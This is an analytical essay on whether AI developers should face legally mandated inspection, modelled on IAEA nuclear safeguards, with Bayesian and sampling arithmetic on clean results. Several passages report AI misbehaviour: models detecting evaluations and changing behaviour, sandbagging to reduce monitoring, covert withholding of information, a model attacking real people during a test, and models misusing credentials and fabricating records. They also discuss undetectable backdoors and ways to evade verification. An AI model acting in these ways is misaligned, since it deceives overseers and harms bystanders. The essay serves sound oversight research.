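States choose whether to take on these duties, but once they have, they no longer choose, visit by visit, whether to admit inspectors. A state that joins the NPT consents before it knows what inspectors will ask to see, and its consent covers awkward requests as well as easy ones. Defenders of voluntary access sometimes point out that nuclear inspection is voluntary too, since no country has to join the treaty, but the comparison with AI depends on what a state can no longer choose after it joins.

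A state can withdraw its consent to inspection by leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice and a statement of its reasons. Its safeguards agreement then ends as well. Leaving is therefore a drastic and public act that affects the whole country, and other governments have time to respond. A state cannot lawfully stay in the treaty while quietly excluding one laboratory, whereas an AI developer under a voluntary arrangement can do the equivalent by declining a single request, and outsiders may never hear of it.

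Large gaps remain because states can choose their obligations, including whether to accept the Additional Protocol. Its measures apply in a country only once that country brings its own protocol into force, as the US State Department's analysis *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* explains. By mid-2025, according to the IAEA, 138 states with comprehensive agreements had done so and more than 40 had not. States can also bargain over the terms. A proposed nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia would permit inspections with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Such inspections would do little to help find undeclared sites.

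A binding legal duty does not guarantee access. Three members of the NPT still had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in 2024, long after the treaty's deadline. Iran has one, but saw almost no inspections for over six months of 2026, as Anadolu Ajansı reported in *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*. In such cases, the duty still provides a standard for judging the state's conduct and a body entitled to take up the failure.

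The five states that the NPT recognises as having nuclear weapons (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are in a position closer to that of today's AI developers. The treaty does not require them to accept safeguards, but each has made a "voluntary-offer agreement" with the IAEA. The idea came out of a dispute in 1967, when Japan and the European Community's members without nuclear weapons objected to a draft treaty that imposed inspections only on countries like themselves, according to the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, in *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*. They worried that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose commercial secrets while their competitors escaped both. The United States offered to open its civilian plants as well, and its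 agreement took effect in 1980.

Under its voluntary safeguards agreement with the IAEA, the US government lists the facilities it will open to inspection, leaving out any with direct significance for national security. The IAEA picks some of them to inspect, and the government can later remove a facility from the list. The Additional Protocol also lets each of the five nuclear-weapon states choose which measures to accept, whereas states with comprehensive safeguards agreements must accept all of them.

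In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards at only ten selected facilities across the five countries, according to JAEA. It concluded that the material there had remained in peaceful activities or that the state had withdrawn it from safeguards, as the agreements allow. That conclusion may be accurate, but it does not show whether these countries are making material for weapons, because they can do so at facilities that are not on the list. The agreements were never meant to establish that, but they spread the burden of inspection and gave the IAEA access to some advanced plants.

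AI developers likewise choose what evaluators see, but their offers are less binding than a voluntary-offer agreement, which is a treaty with fixed procedures at the facilities the IAEA has picked. A developer's offer may be only a short contract or a public promise. Supporters of a legal right conclude that AI evaluation has so far copied the part of the nuclear inspection system that provides the least verification.

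### Proposals for inspecting AI

The comparison with the IAEA became popular in May 2023, when OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the most powerful AI projects would probably need a similar international authority to inspect systems, require audits and restrict how developers released their models. Researchers then began to ask how inspectors would do this.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, and bans on nuclear tests. It finds that, for each of the three, the strongest verification system in widespread use has had no known major failure. This record is encouraging but thin, because there are only a few known attempts at serious cheating and successful cheating might have gone undetected. Earlier, weaker systems did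 fail, most notably by missing secret nuclear facilities.

Baker applies these lessons to the training of AI models on very large numbers of specialised chips. A treaty might, for example, require an independent safety auditor to approve certain high-risk training runs in advance. Inspectors would check that the chips were where their owners said, and that nobody had tampered with the on-chip mechanisms that record their use. Baker concludes that the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those governments overcame in nuclear arms control, but only with substantial preparation. Engineers would first have to develop affordable ways to check the hardware without exposing the owner's data. Even then, a right to count chips would not establish how a model behaves.

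Baker also recommends starting with an incomplete system whose powers can grow quickly when governments want them to. Each of the strongest nuclear systems followed a weaker one. The IAEA inspected individual reactors before it inspected whole countries, and Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. On this view, the voluntary visits of 2026 could be a useful first stage, because they give both sides practice and make later inspections seem less strange. They could also delay a law by making one seem unnecessary. The nuclear history does not show which is more likely, since the big increase in inspection powers came after the failure in Iraq.

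*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sets out ten ways to detect training runs or data centres that break an agreement, assuming that the other side is actively trying to hide them. Three of the ten are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. At a developer, inspectors would interview staff, audit documents and records of training, and possibly review code. Evaluators now do similar work at OpenAI and Anthropic by invitation.

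Five of the other methods need no permission from the country under suspicion. Satellites can look for the heat of a hidden data centre, and analysts can study electricity use, chip imports, large payments and whistleblower reports. Wasil and colleagues describe a way to evade each method. For example, a government could build underground, or place a data centre beside a power station to disguise its electricity use. They also suggest regular interviews with employees, because a determined government or company could stop a whistleblower from contacting anyone. These methods support the case for inspection rights because inspectors need to know where to look. The IAEA's requests for access in North Korea relied partly on satellite pictures from a member state. An AI inspectorate with wide powers but no independent information would have to rely on the developer's account of what exists.

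Wasil and colleagues leave the exact powers of an international institution to later work, but the nuclear texts suggest some that an AI inspector would want. One is the power to choose targets, including some at random. An inspector could pick five of a developer's last hundred training runs on the morning of a visit, so that the company could not prepare those five in advance. Another is the power to demand documents, which is of little use unless the developer also has a duty to keep them. Nuclear operators must keep records for five years, but an AI company without such a duty could lawfully delete its agents' transcripts after thirty days.

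An inspector would also need the power to return when a model or monitoring system changes, or when an answer turns out to be false. If a developer refused any of this, the inspector would report the refusal to somebody who can act on it. Kokotajlo demands a law that specifies how extensive evaluations must be, and such a law would cover some of these powers. At the highest level of assurance, the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would also depend on them, because auditors cannot rule out material deception by a company that controls which records they see.

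Legal powers have drawbacks. Engineers may speak less freely to an inspector who can have their employer fined than to an invited evaluator, and they may bring a lawyer. A developer may also do only what the law requires, and the law may require the wrong things. The IAEA's early focus on declared plants shows how inspectors can follow a routine correctly for years while the danger lies elsewhere. A right to follow up new questions, as in the Additional Protocol, reduces this risk more than a fixed list of tests does.

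### Inspecting companies under domestic law

Supporters of the nuclear comparison sometimes overlook a legal difficulty, which is that the IAEA makes its agreements with states and not with the companies that run nuclear plants. According to IAEA guidance, the agency reports inspection results to the national authority and leaves that authority to inform the operator. AI evaluators, by contrast, deal directly with companies. A treaty on AI would not by itself give inspectors access to a company, because each government would still have to pass a law requiring the company to admit them.

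The United States had to pass a law to implement its own Additional Protocol with the IAEA. Under the statute, as published by the legal database Counsel Stack, international inspectors may enter a location only after the US government has given written notice to its owner, operator or occupant. If the owner withholds consent, the government can ask a court for an administrative search warrant. The IAEA can therefore exercise its right of access at a private company's site only through American law.

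For a government that wants to inspect AI developers on its own territory, ordinary inspection law may be a closer model than the NPT. US mine inspectors must visit every underground mine at least four times a year, without advance notice. If a drug manufacturer refuses a Food and Drug Administration inspection, the law treats drugs from that factory as adulterated, making them illegal to sell. A similar rule for AI would bar a company that refused an inspection from selling its model. The company would lose revenue at once, whereas a state that defies the IAEA may face only years of diplomacy.

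A legislature can also impose inspections on every developer in the country, including those that would never have volunteered, whereas a treaty binds only states that consent to it. The US Supreme Court limited such powers in 1978, when it held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if an employer refuses them entry. Inspectors can get one without evidence of a particular violation by showing that they chose the workplace under a neutral plan. An AI inspectorate could probably work within a similar rule, especially if it selected developers at random.

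The domestic model is weak because the government may not want its inspectors to find problems. It may use a developer's models in its armed forces, or see the company as its best hope against a foreign rival. It also controls the inspectors' budget and what they may publish. In June 2026, for example, the administration decided to stop CAISI from publishing its assessments. IAEA inspectors work for an international body, so the state they inspect cannot simply order them to be silent. A law could protect a domestic inspectorate with secure funding and a duty to publish, or give powers of access to evaluators outside government, though a later legislature could repeal either.

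National inspectors also have no authority over developers abroad. A Chinese official has little reason to trust an American inspector's assurance about an American company, and the same is true in reverse. A country can use its own law to give inspectors the access they need to check that companies at home run their safety measures as they claim. But governments that want to rely on one another's restraint need something closer to the nuclear system, implemented through domestic law in each country.

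## The case that no access can prove a property absent

An inspector with a court order would get the same result as an invited evaluator if they ran the same test on the same model. Sceptics about both kinds of access add that nobody yet knows how to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability or will never deceive its users. If they are right, a legal right of access would only give inspectors more time with tests that cannot rule out either problem.

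Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, distinguishes secrecy that disclosure can cure from opacity that remains after disclosure. Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker treats the method as a trade secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess it if a law forced the company to publish it. Frontier models can recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, and Rost argues that even full access to weights and training logs does not solve that problem. The evidence for this contrast is thin. Rost rated only six oversight systems, without a second rater, and those dealing with the most capable AI also tended to have the weakest institutions, so better institutions might remove part of the difficulty.

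### Tests set a minimum

In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it spent five months building as its hardest hacking test. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target systems in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

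AISI called the successful results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could each have improved them. For the same reason, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show only that it did not break in under AISI's conditions. The successes are also limited as evidence, because a mistake in the router settings gave the models an easier start than AISI intended, and no human defenders tried to stop them. Evaluators can list such conditions and repeat the test without them, but they cannot list methods that nobody has thought of yet.

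A test's budget alone can decide whether a model passes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, and cost $168. In May 2026 AISI was still stopping models at 2.5 million tokens in a standard set of hacking tasks, a limit that AISI said understated what the models could do, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. If AISI had applied that limit to Zero Energy, it would have stopped a typical run about 3% of the way through and recorded a failure.

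Evaluators can reduce this problem by raising the budget in steps. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, they know the model can do more. If the score levels off, they have some reason to think they are near the limit for that method, although a better method could raise the score further.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and this could produce a flat score. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report warned that a model could sandbag to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring of it, and that humans could instruct it to do so.

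Narrower claims are easier to support. For example, if an evaluator spends $20,000, uses better tools than the public has and still can't use a certain model to break into a well-defended network, that is good evidence that nobody with $1,000 and today's public tools could. Such evidence is enough for many practical decisions, but it weakens as public tools improve.

### When the model recognises the test

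The latest British figures on evaluation awareness accompany AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure counts every such run, whatever the model concluded, so it does not show that the model behaved differently in 96% of runs. But AISI had hardly any runs in which the model had not considered the question, and so had little to compare the others against.

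Evaluators usually look for such suspicions in the chain of thought, which helps only if the model writes them down. AISI also measured how hard a maths problem each model could solve without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model AISI had tested before got beyond about six minutes. Earlier in 2026, METR had relied on leading models needing to write out any long chain of reasoning. The new result makes that assumption less safe, at least for mathematics.

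A model can behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages in which the model suspected a test, its rate of covert actions, such as withholding information that mattered to the task, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who saw only the 13.2% figure would have underestimated the rate without those passages by nearly half.

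A study that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggests that evaluators cannot correct for a model's awareness of being tested by assuming that it always improves the model's behaviour. Two OpenAI researchers compared how six models handled warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being under evaluation in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones.

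The model's guess about the purpose of the test mattered most. Models that correctly guessed that they should respect warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought they should resist malicious instructions hidden in the task succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they mistook the genuine warnings for an attack. The researchers tested only six models and matched tests to real cases only approximately. Still, a test score can apparently be too high or too low, and evaluators may not know which.

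The same test results can support opposite readings. In July 2026, during an AISI hacking test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Later models behaved better in follow-up tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models detecting that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

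When a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence than its bad behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

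### A proof that some behaviours can stay hidden

A mathematical result from 2022 sets a firmer limit than the problems described so far, which better tests might one day overcome. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) studies backdoors, hidden mechanisms that let anyone with a secret key change a model's output. Its example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company could secretly tell paying applicants how to guarantee approval with a tiny change to their form, such as altering the amount requested by a few pennies.

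They proved that the bank might be unable to find out, under the following conditions.

| What the examiner can see | Which models the proof covers | What it assumes | What no efficient method can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | Any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) | One-way functions exist | Find a single input on which the altered model and the original differ |
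| All the weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer, trained by a method called random Fourier features | Certain problems about lattices are hard | Tell a model with a backdoor from a clean one |
| All the weights | Random networks with one hidden layer of a common type (ReLU) | A statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard | Tell a model with a backdoor from a clean one |

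A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in very many dimensions, and the hard problem is to find an unusually short step between two of its points. Sparse PCA means finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many noisy measurements. Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, but researchers have tried hard to solve the underlying problems and failed. An "efficient" method is one whose running time stays manageable as the model grows. An unlimited search could find the backdoor, but no inspector could carry one out.

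The white-box results matter most for a legal right of access, because even if a law forced a developer to hand over all of a model's weights and training data, inspectors could not tell whether the model had a backdoor.

The theorem refutes the general claim that somebody with complete access to a model can always check what it will do, but it does not show that such a check would fail on a frontier model. The white-box proofs cover much simpler networks, and a frontier model's weights start out random but are then adjusted through long training. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors could survive that training. Their proofs also concern a trainer who plants a backdoor on purpose, so they don't establish how well inspectors could find a bad tendency that arose by accident.

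In November 2026 Anthropic published a new attack on lattice problems, which raised the question of whether one of the theorem's assumptions still held. The attack needs a quantum computer and works on structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption more efficient. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case that they are secure, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem assumes that problems on arbitrary lattices are hard. These lattices need not have the extra structure, so the theorem appears to stand. Its other two assumptions do not depend on lattices. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who helped prove the theorem, called the attack "very, very theoretical" in NPR's *Anthropic has found a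 theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), though he was talking about its threat to encryption.

A newer theorem also limits the danger from the many attackers who can only slip poisoned examples into a model's training data and hope that it learns their trigger. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a trigger planted only through the labels on such examples cannot have this kind of protection. If training can teach the model the trigger from 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 such examples can run the same training and learn the trigger too. Experiments on four language models agreed with the proof.

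This is of limited use to an inspector, because the defender needs examples of the trigger in action and an inspector who has found nothing has none. Kaneko's proof is also about identifying the trigger, rather than detecting whether one exists. And a developer can do more than poison data, because it controls the weights and the random numbers used in training. The developer under inspection is therefore best placed to use the methods that the newer theorem does not cover.

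Goldwasser and colleagues suggest getting round the problem by checking the training instead of the finished model. The developer would prove that it had run the agreed procedure, and the inspector would supply the random numbers or confirm that they were random. This would cost considerably more than ordinary training. It also works best where both sides can specify the procedure in advance, but AI developers compete by inventing new ones. The inspector would have to be involved before training starts, which developers don't currently offer.

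### What deeper access has found

Despite these limits, evaluators have learned more when they had more access. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment. Researchers at Anthropic gave a language model the hidden objective of getting high scores from the systems that rate answers during training, including by exploiting their supposed quirks, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

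Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, examining the model's internal activity and provoking it with unusual prompts. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and it failed. Because the three successful teams all had both weights and data, the experiment cannot show how much each kind of access contributed. Only one team had restricted access, so luck or skill may also explain part of the difference.

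A 2026 successor, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues), replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and used 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Tools for reading the models' internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only sent prompts and read the answers. This complicates the lesson of the first experiment, because the usefulness of white-box access depends on the methods available for using it, and those are still immature.

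Researchers planted the objectives in both experiments, so they knew the right answer. Evaluators of a real model don't, and if four teams find nothing, they cannot tell whether they missed a hidden objective or there was none. OpenAI now gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to search its models for misbehaviour. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. But the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and do not show how often such misbehaviour happens in real use, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026).

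Apollo accepts much of the sceptics' diagnosis but draws a different conclusion. It argues that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness affects every black-box test, and that they need white-box access to correct for it. Two Anthropic experiments, which an outsider limited to prompts could not have run, show why. In the first, the Mythos Preview model wrote that it suspected a test in 0.8% of cases, but its internal activity showed signs of suspicion in 6.5%. In the second, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to such suspicion in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, so that they would treat the test more like real use. Some kinds of bad behaviour then became more common.

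Apollo Research asks for at least the raw chain of thought, permission to train the model further, versions with fewer safeguards and access to internal activity. If a developer has a method for suppressing evaluation awareness, outside evaluators should get it too. Apollo carries out such evaluations, so it gains from wider access, but its argument does not depend on trusting Apollo. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) made a similar case a year earlier in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, comparing black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope.

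Access to a model's internals can also reveal something that nobody can yet interpret. Anthropic used internal readings to score transcripts from its tests of Mythos 5.2, and in 43% of them awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice by the model, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how far to adjust the other results.

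Deeper access therefore makes evaluators more likely to find a hidden tendency if there is one, so finding nothing is stronger evidence that there is none. A law could secure this access for evaluators whom developers would otherwise limit to prompting the model. Even with deeper access, though, finding nothing falls far short of proving that the tendency is absent.

### Why inspectors cannot weigh a capability

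Nuclear inspectors cannot prove absence either, but they can state their measurement error in kilograms and compare it with the amount that matters. The IAEA uses 8 kg of plutonium as the approximate amount that might be enough to make a first bomb. If the records and the measured stock agree to within 1 kg, any theft was probably too small for a weapon. No evaluator can measure an AI model's honesty to within a stated margin or say how much dishonesty would be too much.

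The closest thing to a unit of AI capability is the time a task takes a human, as in AISI's maths problems. This is useful for comparing models, but a 40-minute maths problem is not equivalent to a 40-minute hacking task. The measure also fails for the most capable models. In May 2026 the newest models passed so many of AISI's shorter hacking tasks that the upper error bounds on their abilities became very large, so the tests could not set a useful limit on what the models could do.

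Material accounting also relies on the fact that removing plutonium from a store reduces the amount left there, but copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged. Further training can also give a model new abilities after the inspectors have gone, without any delivery of material that would raise suspicion.

AI training also leaves traces that are harder to read than those of uranium enrichment. Particles of enriched uranium can contradict an operator's account years later, and laboratories agree on how to interpret them. Training leaves its trace in billions of weights, and researchers can so far interpret only fragments of it. Unlike uranium, a model may also behave differently during an inspection, although the people who handle uranium may do so too.

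### What inspectors can still check

These limits apply to only some of what an AI developer does. Chips, electricity and computing time can all be measured in agreed units. If a company declares three large training runs but its data centres did enough computing for five, an inspector can ask what the rest of the computing was for. The answer could reveal an undeclared model. Records can also show whether the company ran a safety test before release, and whether anybody acted on the result.

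Developers' own safety arguments already allow for such checks. According to the table of contents of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this partly on experience with earlier models and partly on tests, and it lists undetected evaluation awareness among the limitations. The report then argues that, if such a misalignment did exist, measures such as monitoring, protection of the weights, review of code changes and isolated environments for AI agents might still prevent a catastrophe.

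Inspectors can check much of this second line of defence, even though they cannot confirm the claim about the models' hidden tendencies. They can find out which agents the monitors cover, try to get harmless test code past the reviewers and test whether an isolated machine can reach the internet. These checks would be useful, although Anthropic rates its measures as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from this kind of hidden misalignment.

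Checking a company's practices raises some of the same problems as checking its models, because some practices work only if the model behaves in a certain way. A company may monitor every agent, keep perfect logs and still miss a plan that an agent never wrote down. In May 2026 Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drawing partly on interviews with 25 experts, wrote in *Loss of Oversight* that they expected the means of overseeing AI to erode without effective intervention. By December Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. An inspector can still establish that a monitor is running and what it covers, but it is becoming harder to establish how much it would catch.

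## What a clean result shows

A result is clean when an examination looked for a property and did not find it. Its value as evidence depends on the detection probability, the chance that the examination would have found the property if it were there. Much of the dispute between supporters of voluntary access, supporters of a legal right and sceptics is about how high this probability is.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the exact relation. Let p be the probability that the property is present before anyone examines the model, and β (beta) the chance that the examination misses it if it is present. The detection probability is then 1 − β. If the examination never raises a false alarm, then after a clean result:

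probability that the property is present = pβ / (pβ + 1 − p)

If 100 out of 1,000 models would sabotage their overseers' work, p is 10%. An examination with a detection probability of 80% exposes 80 of the saboteurs and misses 20. Those 20 get clean results, as do the 900 harmless models, so about 2% of the models with clean results are saboteurs (20 out of 920). If the detection probability is only 20%, the examination misses 80 saboteurs, and the share is about 8% (80 out of 980). The second examination lowers the risk only from 10% to about 8%, yet after either examination the evaluators could truthfully report that they found no sabotage in a model with a clean result.

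Readers may also start from different values of p. Someone who initially put the probability of sabotage at 50% would still put it at about 17% after a clean result from the better examination. Two people can therefore accept everything in an evaluator's report and still disagree about whether the developer should release the model.

False alarms weaken the evidence from an alarm much more than the evidence from a clean result. If the better examination also flags 10% of harmless models, the risk after a clean result is 2.4% instead of 2.2%, but the flagged models include 90 harmless ones and only 80 saboteurs. Nuclear inspectors generally keep the chance of a false alarm to around 1%, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). Charnock and colleagues expect wider access to AI models to reduce both kinds of error, because evaluators with more time and context can rerun doubtful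 tests.

A second clean result helps only if the second examination could catch saboteurs that the first missed. If two independent examinations each have an 80% chance of detecting a saboteur, together they would miss 4 of the 100, and the risk after two clean results would be about 0.4%. If both miss the same 20 models because those models recognise a test, the risk stays at 2%. Further clean results, even ten of them, may therefore add little to the first if the evaluators all prompt the model in much the same way.

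### When absence of evidence counts

Elliott Sober's philosophy paper *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009) examines the common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, using fossils as its main example. Finding a fossil midway in form between two living species favours the hypothesis that they share an ancestor over the hypothesis that they do not. Failing to find such a fossil must then favour separate ancestry, because if an observation favours one hypothesis over another, failing to make that observation favours the other.

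However, finding something and failing to find it need not be equally strong evidence. Few animals leave fossils and people find few of those, so a fruitless search was likely even if the species do share an ancestor. The failed search is therefore very weak evidence against common ancestry. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is a fair warning about searches that would probably miss what they were looking for, but it is wrong about thorough ones.

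Sober also discusses a fishing example that goes back to the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Every fish in a fisherman's net is more than ten inches long, because smaller fish escape through the holes. He would have made the same catch whether all the fish in the lake were that long or half of them were small, so he can't use it to tell which is true. An evaluator who sees only the transcripts that a developer's filter has passed is in the same position.

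Sober's remedy is to reason from the fullest description of the observation. A reader who knows that the evaluators found no sabotage in 40 transcripts that the developer picked should reason from that, not just from the fact that they found no sabotage. The fuller description can even reverse the conclusion, for instance if it shows that the developer refused a request that an honest developer would probably have granted.

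The essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* explains that the probability before a test must equal the average of the possible probabilities after it, weighted by how likely each outcome is. In the example above, the better examination has an 8% chance of exposing a given model and a 92% chance of coming back clean. Exposure would raise the risk from 10% to 100%, and a clean result would lower it to 2.2%, so the weighted average is still 10%.

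Opposite outcomes cannot both be evidence for the same conclusion. In 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was an ominous sign, because it suggested that they were waiting for the right moment. Actual sabotage would also have alarmed him. Some arguments about evaluation awareness come close to this mistake. If a model's bad behaviour in a test is evidence that it is dangerous, then its good behaviour must be at least slight evidence that it is not. Evaluation awareness can make that evidence almost worthless, but good behaviour cannot be evidence of danger if bad behaviour is too.

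### A thousand tests without a failure

Evaluators often run the same kind of test many times, and can then put a limit on how often a model misbehaves. Suppose they give an AI agent n tasks and it sabotages none of them. If it sabotages tasks at a true rate r, the chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − r)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

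(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 clean tasks, evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such series of 1,000 tasks.

A sabotage rate of 0.3% may still be far too high. If a developer's agents carry out 10 million tasks a month, 1,000 clean tests are compatible with up to 30,000 acts of sabotage a month. Evaluators would need about 30 million clean tests to lower the upper bound to one in 10 million. Charnock and colleagues point out that when evaluators must use a developer's commercial product, query limits can stop them from getting statistically significant results.

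The calculation also covers only conditions like those the evaluators sampled. If all 1,000 tasks were short coding jobs, the limit doesn't apply to an agent that manages a server for a week. If the model recognised every task as a test, the limit applies only to its behaviour under test. A model with a hidden instruction to misbehave after a certain date could pass any number of tests before that date. More tests under the same conditions reduce the error from a small sample, but not the error from sampling the wrong conditions.

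The same arithmetic applies to the examiners' own record. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment with a planted objective, all three teams with full access found it. Even if those teams were a random sample of competent auditors, three successes out of three are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection probability as low as 37%. The strongest nuclear verification systems, which Baker reviewed, have a good record, but it has the same weakness because it is short.

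### How many items inspectors must check

Nuclear inspectors rarely have time to measure everything in a store, so they check a random sample. Consider a store with 1,000 sealed cans of plutonium, each holding 0.8 kg. Someone who wanted 8 kg, roughly enough for a first bomb, would have to empty ten cans. If inspectors check n of the N cans, each empty can has a chance of about 1 − n/N of escaping them, and all d empty cans escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β, the chance of a miss that the inspectors will accept, and solving for n gives the IAEA's basic formula:

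n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

If 10 of 1,000 cans are empty (N = 1,000, d = 10), inspectors need to check 259 of them, about a quarter, to have a 95% chance (β = 0.05) of picking at least one empty can. The IAEA commonly uses the lower detection probabilities in the first three rows below.

| Chance of picking at least one of ten empty cans | Accepted chance of missing all ten (β) | Cans to check out of 1,000 |
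|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 23 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 67 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 206 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 259 |

A modest sample works because the thief needs ten cans to make a bomb. If one can held enough, inspectors would have to check 950 of the 1,000 to have a 95% chance of picking it. This is a serious problem for AI, because a single undeclared training run might be the one that matters. Random sampling works better for faults that recur, such as alarms that nobody reviewed.

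A thief might instead take a tenth of the plutonium from each of 100 cans. Inspectors would then need to check only 30 cans to have a 95% chance of picking one the thief had stolen from, but they would have to notice that 0.08 kg was missing from it. The IAEA therefore divides a sample between quick methods that detect an empty can and precise ones that detect a small shortfall.

The detection probability depends on picking a defective item and on recognising it. If the instrument in the original example detected an empty can only half the time, checking 259 cans would give a detection probability of about 75% instead of 95%. The IAEA can estimate how well its instruments work from a long record of inspectors and plant operators measuring the same items. AI evaluators can select transcripts at random as easily as an inspector selects cans, but they have no comparable record of how often a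 competent reader recognises sabotage.

All of this depends on the inspectors choosing the sample. Suppose the operator can keep the ten empty cans out of it, perhaps by recording them as stored in an area closed for repairs. The inspectors could check the other 990 cans and find them all full. Their detection probability would be zero, and under Bayes' rule a 10% suspicion would stay at 10%. An operator could get a similar result by borrowing full cans from another plant for the day of the visit, or by substituting dummies. The IAEA's glossary lists both among the concealment methods that inspectors must plan for.

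### Detection goals

Before its inspectors visit, the IAEA has to decide how much missing material would matter and how quickly they need to notice its loss. It measures the amount against a "significant quantity", such as the 8 kg of plutonium in the example above, which allows for material lost during manufacture. It sets the timing by starting from how long it would take to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming the necessary plants exist and somebody has already tested the process.

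| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make bomb components |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| Either of them in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

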